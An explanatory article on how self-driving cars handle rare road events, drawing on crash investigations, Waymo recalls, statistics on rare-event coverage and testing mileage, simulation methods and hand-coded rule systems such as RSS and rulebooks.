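# How robots and self-driving cars handle rare events: rules, fuzzy logic, uncertainty estimates and their limits

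## Rare road events and how a driving robot works

A self-driving car is a robot that drives on public roads with no person at the controls. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which finds distances by timing laser pulses) measure what is around it, and software turns the measurements into steering and braking. Most of what the car meets is routine. The rest is called the long tail, the many kinds of rare event that together make up a large share of what can go wrong. Delivery robots, drones and warehouse machines have a long tail too, but the public record is most extensive for cars because US authorities publish crash investigations and recall filings.

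Engineers have tried to handle rare events with hand-written rules, fuzzy logic (reasoning in degrees of truth instead of yes or no), estimates of a model's uncertainty, and cautious fallbacks such as slowing down or calling a person. More recently, they have also tried neural networks that reason about a scene in words. Rare events cause problems in different parts of the car's system, so what each method has to fix varies from one event to another.

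### An object, a combination, a meaning

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, with "other" for anything unknown. A person walking beside a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a bicyclist. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path".

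In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup straddled the middle turn lane and the travel lane beside it. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had riders, and nobody was injured. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

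In the third event, the light facing the car is red, but a police officer standing in the junction waves the car through. This example is hypothetical, though similar scenes are on record. In Austin in May 2026, a Waymo stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove in. An officer had just directed another car into the junction, and the two cars collided at low speed. This is Waymo's own account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The account does not include the colour of the light or whether any officer signalled to the Waymo.

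The woman with the bicycle was a rare object for that software because she did not fit its categories. The backwards pickup was a rare combination, since trucks and tow trucks are common and only their arrangement was odd. The officer at the red light creates a rare meaning, because every element is ordinary and in its ordinary place, but the rule that normally follows from them no longer holds. Freeway police create another rare meaning when they run a "traffic break", driving slowly ahead of the traffic to hold it back. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes one on a Bay Area freeway in November 2026, where a Waymo tried to get past the patrol cars until an officer steered into its path. A classifier would have labelled the patrol cars as cars, without indicating that they were holding traffic back.

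These categories overlap. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding one on a loose pole. At the fixed sign, a car stops, lets the person cross if they intend to, and then goes. At the worker's sign, it must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The combination of hand and loose pole changes the sign's meaning, so the example belongs in both categories.

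Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with odd objects, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, but that events that depend on human behaviour are trickier. He gave no figures and was arguing for systems that reason, so this is one informed opinion.

### From a laser pulse to the brakes

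Classical driving software works in stages. Perception finds what is around the robot, prediction forecasts how those things will move, and planning chooses the robot's own path. A control stage then turns the path into steering and braking commands. The Uber car was a test vehicle and its software is now old, but it is a useful example because the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go at each moment.

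A little over five seconds before the crash, a laser pulse leaves the roof of the car, bounces off the woman or her bicycle about 100 metres ahead, and returns after roughly 0.7 millionths of a second. The delay gives the distance. Perception software combines many such returns into the outline of an object, tracks its speed and heading, and labels it. Prediction software uses the label to assign the object a goal. For a "vehicle" in a travel lane, the goal is to move along that lane with the traffic. The software draws several possible paths from that goal and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). Planning software then checks whether any of those paths crosses the car's own, and the car drives on if none does.

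Two design choices made it dangerous for an object's label to keep changing. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It assumed the object was standing still and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
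|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | standing still or moving along the left lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | standing still, partly in the car's path |

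The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but every forecast in the list had her either stationary in another lane or moving along that lane. Neither forecast gave the car a reason to brake until she was partly in front of the car.

Uber had limited the software to braking at 7 metres per second squared, and to increasing that braking by 5 metres per second squared each second. From 45 mph (about 20 metres per second), a full stop within those limits takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The car could therefore have stopped in time if the software had correctly forecast her path at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. If a hazard called for braking beyond the limits, the software treated it as an emergency and held back the brakes for one second while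 it checked for a false alarm or the human operator took over.

The right label might not have saved her either. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could forecast their movement only from observed speed, and only while it kept the label "pedestrian". The error began in perception, where the label for the rare object was doubtful, and became a confident wrong forecast when that label was passed to prediction. After the crash, Uber changed how the software used tracking history.

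A correct label can also mislead the stages after it. In December 2024, a Waymo turning right in West Hollywood braked hard but hit a sidewalk delivery robot at 4 mph. Waymo's spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) that the software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that it is more cautious around pedestrians and children. Unlike most inanimate objects, however, a delivery robot can pause at a kerb and then drive into the road.

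The car predicted the towed pickup's motion incorrectly. It had evidently detected the pickup, since Waymo says the car forecast its motion. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, adds that the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned, so the pickup never swung into line behind the tow truck. Waymo has not published the incorrect forecast. A plausible guess is that the software expected the pickup to travel in a direction that matched its angle and so clear the lane, but it kept sliding along half in the lane.

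When an officer waves a car through a red light, the error occurs in planning. Perception can detect the light and the person, and prediction can correctly forecast that the person will stay put, but the planner will still hold the car at the line because red means stop. It is worse when an officer holds back a car that has a green light and the planner sends it through. Prediction also fails if it assumes that other drivers are obeying the lights, because they are now obeying the officer. Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over junctions where traffic is directed manually, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

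### Which parts people write and which parts the machine learns

Some of this chain is hand-written code, and some is neural networks trained on examples. In the Uber car, engineers seem to have written the rules for the goal attached to each label, the dropping of the tracking history and the one-second delay. Developers now almost always use learned models for tasks such as recognising a shape as a bicycle, because nobody can write out what every bicycle looks like from every angle.

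Driving systems have come to rely more on learning. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional chain as too reliant on predefined rules and prone to losing information between stages. The loss of the woman's tracking history is a fair example. Some developers have switched to end-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions.

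Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much of the software in today's robotaxis is written by hand and how much is learned from data. Companies disclose little, even in public filings to the regulator. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, which is marked "NR", for "not reported", in both the towed-truck filing and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo submitted the latter after one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley.

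That second filing does describe part of how the software works. A collision required several conditions at once: the perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. The car therefore uses a score, probably a learned one although the filing does not make this clear, together with a map that Waymo prepares to its own specification. Both failed in the case of the pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing. Waymo stated there that it had designed features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features sound like written rules, though a company can also design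 a behaviour by choosing what to train the software on.

### The basic terms

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which its developer designed it to operate. According to the NTSB, the domain Uber set for its Tempe tests covered speeds up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The woman crossed a dry road inside that domain, and Waymo reported that the Austin collision also happened within its system's domain. Such limits can keep a car away from hazards the company has thought of, such as snow, but not from an odd event on a street inside the domain.

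An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs in kind from the data a model learned from, as when a car trained only on sunny days encounters rain. Koopman adds that such inputs need not be extreme. A model trained on dry and wet roads may not have learned how to handle a damp one, and could arbitrarily treat it as either. He also distinguishes a trickier case, an event that is a normal part of driving but too rare to appear in the training data, such as a patch of oil on dry asphalt.

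There are two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real randomness, so more training data would not remove it. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may step out now or in three seconds, and more recordings of kerbs will not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so the right data would reduce it. For example, a model trained without horse-drawn carriages has no good basis for predicting how fast one pulls away, but some recordings of carriages would provide it.

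A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a car's software labels a hundred objects "pedestrian" with 80% confidence each, and 80 of them turn out to be pedestrians, it is well calibrated on those objects. The same software can still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar streets. In Koopman's view, machine learning tends to be overconfident exactly when it acts on an unfamiliar case.

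### Rare, unfamiliar and dangerous

People in the industry use the term "edge case" for events that are rare, unfamiliar or dangerous, but these three properties need separate treatment. An event is rare if it seldom happens on the road, unfamiliar if the model's training data contained little or nothing like it, and dangerous if a wrong response can hurt someone.

An event can be rare, unfamiliar to the model, or dangerous without being the other two. A hot-air balloon drifting over the street is rare, but it endangers nobody and is not unfamiliar if the training data contains a few balloons. Bare trees in December are unfamiliar to a model trained only on summer data, but they are common and pose little threat. A car braking hard ahead is dangerous, but common and familiar.

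Serious mistakes come from treating one property as a stand-in for another, such as unfamiliarity for rarity. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked both rain and construction zones, although yellow raincoats are not rare. After driverless cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, NHTSA's administrator wrote to developers that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). An event can also become familiar while remaining rare. Waymo called the backwards pickup "exceptionally rare", and it is presumably as rare now as it was in 2023, but since the software update it is no longer new to the fleet.

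Koopman goes further, arguing that any mistake a self-driving car makes, short of an equipment fault, is by definition an edge case, something the system had too little training on. That seems too strong, because developers could then identify unfamiliar situations only after a failure, when they need to check for them beforehand. It also fits the school bus incidents badly. NHTSA is investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had deployed the remedy. By then school buses were no longer unexpected, and the cause may as easily be how the system learned, or a conflict between behaviours, as a shortage of examples.

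Developers can write a rule for a common event or a known failure, collect recordings of it, and test whether the fix worked. An event that is rare, unfamiliar and dangerous is harder to handle the first time it appears. Human drivers get through many of these events. According to Koopman, they notice that something is off, reduce their exposure to gain time, and muddle through. The problem is how software can do the same when nobody has written a rule for the situation or recorded an example of it.

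## Why no list of rare events is ever complete

A company can find more rare events by driving more. It sends its cars out, records the problems they run into, fixes each one and sends the cars out again. This works quickly while the same few problems keep coming back, but slowly when almost every problem is new, and there are good reasons to think that is the case in driving.

### Common surprises and very rare ones

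Suppose a self-driving car can meet 100 types of rare event that each occur once per million miles, and another 100,000 types that each occur once per billion miles. The first group produces 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001 events per mile. The second produces 100,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, which is also 0.0001. Together, the two groups produce one rare event every 5,000 miles.

Now let the fleet drive 10 million miles, and let the engineers permanently fix every type of event it meets.

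| | 100 common types | 100,000 very rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in 10 million miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types the fleet meets | all 100 | about 995 |
| Surprises in the next 10 million miles, after the fixes | 0 | about 990 |

The engineers have fixed nearly 1,100 types of event, but the car still meets a surprise about every 10,000 miles. Fixing the 100 common types halved the number of surprises per mile, and fixing the other 995 removed only another half a percent of the original number. Halving what remains would take roughly another 690 million miles of driving.

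Statisticians would call a long tail like this one a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, imagined a fleet that has a dangerous surprise every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, the fleet encounters each about ten times and, with luck, the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, the fleet's safety record before any fixes would be the same, but it would encounter only about 1% of the types, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

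These round numbers are illustrations, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The main argument for a heavy tail in driving is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Two hundred of them can form about 1.3 million different groups of three. Most of those groups don't matter, but a few change what the car should do, as the road worker's hand on a loose stop sign did. Local customs add more cases. Koopman lists some from his own experience, including chairs that reserve parking spaces, students racing across a busy road just before class, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. New things also keep appearing, such as sidewalk delivery robots, which nobody could have listed before they existed.

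A fair objection to the arithmetic is that it treats every type of event as a separate repair. A car that learns to steer around any solid object in its lane no longer needs separate fixes for ladders, mattresses and sofas. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman writes that generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situation will help, but that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing could still be inadequate if the tail is heavy. The number of surprises left therefore depends on how well the software generalises, as well as on what happens on the road.

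ISO 21448, an international standard that covers automated driving, has developers search for hazardous scenarios and address them until the remaining risk is reasonable. It assumes that they will reach that point before release. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this may be impossible if hazards are heavy-tailed. They consider UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, better suited to such hazards because it allows for substantial uncertainty at release and requires developers to keep measuring and fixing problems afterwards.

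### Estimating what has not happened yet

A developer can use the Good-Turing estimate, named after the British mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, to estimate how much of the tail of rare events is still unseen without knowing how many types it contains. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of events seen. If a company has logged 1,000 unusual events and 300 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is about 30%.

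To see why, we can shuffle the 1,000 events and go through them one at a time. The last event is new only if its type appears nowhere else in the log. Any event is equally likely to come last, and 300 of the 1,000 are one-offs, so the last event is new 30% of the time. The chance that the 1,001st event is new is nearly the same, about 30%.

The estimate works well on the example in the table. In its first 10 million miles, the fleet logs about 2,000 surprises, of which about 990 are one-offs, so the estimate is just under 50%. This is correct because the very rare types produce half of all surprises and the fleet has encountered hardly any of those types. The estimate also distinguishes Koopman's two fleets, which their safety records could not do. After a billion miles, each fleet has logged about 1,000 surprises, but almost none are one-offs in the fleet with 100 types, compared with about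 99% in the other fleet.

The estimate assumes that events are independent and that their mix does not change. A new city, season or software update changes the mix. Events can also share a cause. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. Logging each stall separately could add hundreds of repeated entries from one event, which would make the log look more complete than it is.

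The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its events. If "animal in the road" is one type, a deer, a dog and an escaped cow are three sightings of it. If each animal is its own type, they are three one-offs, and the estimate goes up. The log also contains only events that a person or system noticed. If a car confidently mistakes an odd event for an ordinary one and nothing goes wrong, the log won't include it. A 30% estimate is therefore probably best read as a warning that the list is far from complete, while a low estimate is weaker evidence that the list is nearly complete. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing events are in either case.

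### How far a fleet must drive to show it is safe

Instead of relying on a list of rare events, a developer might try to prove that a car is safe from its driving record. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how far the car would have to drive.

They started from the human record. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly that dangerous. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is

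e^(−rm), where r = 1.09/100,000,000.

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers, r, has a chance of e^(−rm) of driving m miles without a death. This chance falls to 5% when m = ln(20)/r, which is 3.00 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can conclude at 95% confidence that its true death rate is below the human one. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

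Showing a clear improvement requires many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human one. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 44. Chance alone moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of ten or eleven is only just large enough to be convincing. The same paper criticises such calculations for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which is calculated from the exact probability of no deaths.

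Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). The fleet was therefore adding about 50 million miles a quarter and must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. At that pace, it would take more than twenty years to reach 5 billion miles, although the fleet is growing.

RAND's test requires 275 million miles without a death, so reaching that mileage is not enough to pass it. Waymo does not report deaths separately. It groups them with other "serious injury or worse" crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of US road, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets without freeways.

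A deeper problem is that the inference assumes an unchanged system, used in an unchanged way, as Strigini pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange between engineers on a safety mailing list. Koopman wrote that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates the earlier experience, and so does every change in the surroundings. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases, on the grounds that dividing them would leave too few miles in each group. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's overall effect on road injuries, but less useful for judging this week's software on an event that last year's software never encountered. The difficulty is not limited to cars. In the same exchange, Ladkin complained that the RAND researchers had overlooked work on aerospace systems from almost a quarter of a century before.

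### Why rare events are hard to learn from

A learned model may gain little from a rare event even after a fleet has recorded it. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity slows testing and also impairs learning.

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. The training program calculates an adjustment for each example in a batch, then applies the average, called the gradient. If the aim is to avoid crashes, hours of ordinary driving contain almost no information about which way to adjust, so the adjustments from those hours point in all directions and cancel out in the long run. Only critical moments, such as near misses, consistently move the network in a useful direction.

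Suppose one moment in a million is critical and each batch holds 10,000 moments. About 99 batches in 100 then contain no critical moment, so the corrections they give the network are pure noise as far as crashes are concerned. The remaining batch usually contains one critical moment, whose signal is mixed with noise from 9,999 ordinary ones.

Liu and Feng state this as a theorem about variance, a measure of how much an estimate scatters around the right answer. Let ρ be the share of examples that are critical. A developer can estimate the gradient by averaging the corrections from all the examples, or by counting the ordinary ones as zero and keeping only the critical ones. Both estimates are right in the long run, but the first has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second. If one example in a million is critical, a developer using the first method needs at least a million times as many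 examples to get an equally precise gradient.

The factor of 1/ρ depends on corrections typically being as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. Liu and Feng argue that this can hold early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random. Once the network has mastered ordinary driving, ordinary examples should need only small corrections, and the penalty would presumably shrink. A factor of a million is therefore better treated as a bad case than as a constant.

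The theorem suggests training only on the critical moments, but somebody has to identify them first. Liu and Feng point out that crash recordings are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash. Even in a crash recording, most of the driving before the other driver's dangerous move may be ordinary and useless for learning about crashes.

Rarity also makes prediction harder, because false alarms can far outnumber correct warnings. Suppose software watches for drivers about to swerve into the car's lane, which happens in one moment in a million. If it catches every real case and raises a false alarm in one ordinary moment in a thousand, then over a million moments it gives one correct warning and about a thousand false ones. A car that brakes at every warning is a nuisance and may cause a rear-end crash. If the developer makes the software less sensitive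 to stop the false alarms, it may miss the one real case.

### Making rare events happen in simulation

A simulator lets developers produce dangerous events without waiting for them or hurting anyone. But simulating ordinary traffic does not help much. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that almost all the runs in random testing can be safe cases. Estimating an accident probability p to within a relative error ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs. For an accident that happens in one run in 100,000, and an error of 10%, that is 10 million runs.

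Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed to estimate how often crashes happen. The developer makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than they are on the road, and gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one real journey in 10,000, and a crash is possible only when it does. The developer has it brake violently in one simulated journey in 10, which is 1,000 times as often as in reality. Suppose 1,000 runs include about 100 violent stops, and 20 of those end in a crash. Each counts as a thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is 20/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one crash in 50,000 journeys. Ordinary simulation would need about 50,000 runs to produce one crash.

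In real traffic, nobody knows in advance which conditions to exaggerate. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, had the computer search for them:

1. They trained models of human drivers on recordings of US highway traffic. These models describe how other cars normally behave.
2. They ran a batch of simulated journeys with a self-driving car in the traffic and scored each journey by how close the car came to a collision.
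3. They took the most dangerous part of the batch, usually somewhere between the worst 1% and the worst 20%, and shifted the simulator's settings towards the conditions in those journeys.
4. They repeated this until dangerous journeys were common, and then used the weights to calculate how likely they would be in normal traffic.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary simulation. Because the simulator also runs faster than real time and on many processors at once, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated a gain over road testing of 10 to 300 times per processor. The method also ranks dangerous scenarios by how likely they are in normal traffic, so engineers know what to fix first. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues took a related approach in which simulated cars learned when to make a dangerous move by training only on critical moments.

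A factor of 2 to 20 helps, but it is small compared with the distances involved. It also came from a highway scene, which is simpler than a city junction. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of importance-sampling estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most such methods could handle only short scenes with a few other road users.

A simulator can sample only what its model can produce, so it is much better at finding new combinations of familiar elements than at finding anything new to the model. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated accident probability is meaningful only if developers can estimate how normal traffic behaves. A model trained on ordinary highway recordings might exaggerate hard braking, late merging and tailgating, but it will not produce a tow truck dragging a pickup backwards at an angle. If the model gives an event zero probability,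 making rare events a thousand times more likely will still not produce it. Developers can add the towed pickup by hand, but they have to think of it first, which is the original problem with a list.

### A good average with an unfinished tail

Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that driverless cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's record since then suggests that, despite these obstacles, its cars are safer than human drivers, at least on the streets where they drive.

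In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The comparison covers more than 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries and that human drivers would have had about 58.

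Waymo produced these numbers itself, but they are worth taking seriously because the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA, publishes the data behind the comparison, and takes its methods from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent paper it lists, by Waymo researchers in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the paper's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo's cars could be worse than the average human driver on these streets only if most of that improvement were an artefact, which seems unlikely.

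The size of the improvement is less certain because it depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses police-reported crashes from the areas it serves, gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the benchmark depends heavily on which streets it covers. It also includes the drunk and distracted drivers who are actually on the road, which makes it easier to beat than a benchmark of only sober, attentive drivers.

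Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low unless its cars could handle many of the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. Its examples are a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and another driver running a red light, which it says its fleet now meets regularly. The argument is sound for events this common, but not for very rare ones, because they hardly affect the average. Across the five cities, Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose the cars cannot handle ten further types of event, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles and always injures someone. Together they would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 80% below the human rate instead of 82%.

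The comparison leaves out many failures. A car that stalls in a power cut or blocks a fire engine may delay an ambulance without hitting anything. The comparison also leaves out freeway driving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that in 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways until it could show that its cars safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone. The newspaper also analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Both findings can be true because the regulator was concerned with particular situations, while the crash rate is an average over all of them.

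Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in overall harm only the starting point. He and Widen describe a hypothetical technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Waymo's figures don't show this pattern, since its pedestrian injury crashes have fallen more than its injury crashes overall. But a breakdown by type of victim would not reveal that a car drives very well in ordinary traffic yet cannot handle a roadside emergency.

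A growing fleet also encounters rare events more often. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles per lifetime. Fewer than one driver in a hundred would encounter an event in their lifetime if it occurs once per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars, which drive 50 million miles a quarter, would encounter it about twice a year.

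## Hand-coded rules and how they fail in unusual situations

Engineers can write a rule for an event before any car has encountered it. The rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the light ahead is red, stop at the line", and the car's perception or prediction software determines whether the condition holds. Writing a rule doesn't require recordings of the event, which is a large advantage when the event is rare. Rules become difficult to use when several apply at once or when none does.

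### States, conditions and priorities

The right action often depends on what the car was already doing. A car approaching a stop sign and a car that has just stopped at it detect the same sign, but only the second may go. Programmers handle this with a state machine, which lists the situations the car can be in (its states) and the conditions that move it from one to another (its transitions). A small one for school buses, which US drivers generally have to stop for while children get on or off, might look like this:

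| State | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | a bus ahead has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out | Stopping |
| Stopping | the car's speed is zero | Waiting |
| Waiting | the lights are off and the arm is in | Driving |

The software checks only the conditions for the current state, many times a second. A car in the "waiting" state stays in that state even if the road ahead is clear, because no transition out of it depends on a clear road.

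Suppose the engineers also want the car to get out of the way of buses and ambulances. They add a rule that, in any state, the car must drive on if it is blocking a priority vehicle. The car can now leave the "waiting" state in two ways. If the bus still has its arm out and the software calculates that the car is blocking it, one rule requires the car to wait and the other requires it to drive on. Unless the engineers deliberately rank the two rules, the order in which the program checks them will determine which one applies.

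### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to turn a driver's duties into mathematics. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS leaves the choice of route and speed to other software, whether hand-coded or learned by a neural network. It checks the plans that software proposes and makes the car brake when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a minimum.

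The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. The car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or more. The vehicle ahead brakes at B at most.

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, pessimistically assuming that it was accelerating. The third gives its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead, which the formula subtracts because that vehicle also moves forward while it stops.

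For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. If the response time is half a second and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A car at that speed covers 40 metres in two seconds, which happens to match the two-second gap that human drivers learn to keep.

If the assumptions hold, the car cannot run into the vehicle ahead. This follows from the laws of motion, so nobody has to drive 275 million miles to show it. But the gap the car needs depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car can count on braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs only 13 metres instead of 40. If the vehicle ahead hits a wall and stops dead, the car needs 65. Someone has to decide which of these cases to guard against, and a car that guards against all of them will leave gaps that other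 drivers keep filling.

RSS also has rules about cutting in, right of way, blocked views and avoiding crashes that others would cause. All of them use the positions and speeds of other road users, so RSS cannot make up for a perception system that gets those wrong. Uber's software made this kind of error in Tempe, where it repeatedly treated a walking woman as stationary.

### Ranking the rules

RSS covers safety, but a car also has to obey traffic law, respect local custom and reach its destination. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposes a way to combine these aims. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores a possible course of action by how severely it violates the rule, with zero meaning that it complies. The rulebook also specifies which rules outrank others.

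The car compares two plans as follows. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule on which A scores worse, A scores better on some higher-ranked rule. Consider a car that has stopped for a school bus and seems to be in its way:

| Rule, highest first | Plan A: stay | Plan B: drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | 0 | 0 |
| Stay stopped for a loading school bus | 0 | 1 violation |
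| Do not block a bus or emergency vehicle | 10 seconds | 0 |
| Reach the destination promptly | 10 seconds late | 0 |

Plan A is worse on the two lower rules but better on the school-bus rule, which outranks them, so the car stays. If the engineers swapped the second and third rules, the car would drive past the bus even with the same scores.

Engineers can leave two rules in a rulebook unranked when they see no reason to prefer one, and can rank them later or add lower-ranked rules for a particular city. However, the car then sometimes cannot determine which of two plans is better and needs another way to choose. Under strict ranking, a tiny violation of a high rule outweighs any violation of lower rules, however large, so a car might wait behind a broken-down van for an hour rather than put one wheel over the centre line. Engineers can build a tolerance into the scoring of each rule, but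 they have to set it by judgement.

### Why engineers still write rules

The investigation of Uber's crash in Tempe may provide the strongest evidence for using hand-coded rules. The NTSB could reconstruct the assumptions Uber's software applied to the woman at each moment and connect them to particular design choices, because people had written those choices down. Investigators would have had much less to examine if a single network had turned camera images directly into steering. Uber could then change the specific choices the investigation had identified.

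Engineers can also check rules in ways that learned models mostly do not allow. A program can search every combination of a rule set's conditions for one in which the car both brakes and accelerates. Engineers can also compare the code directly with traffic law, because the law is itself largely a set of conditions and required actions.

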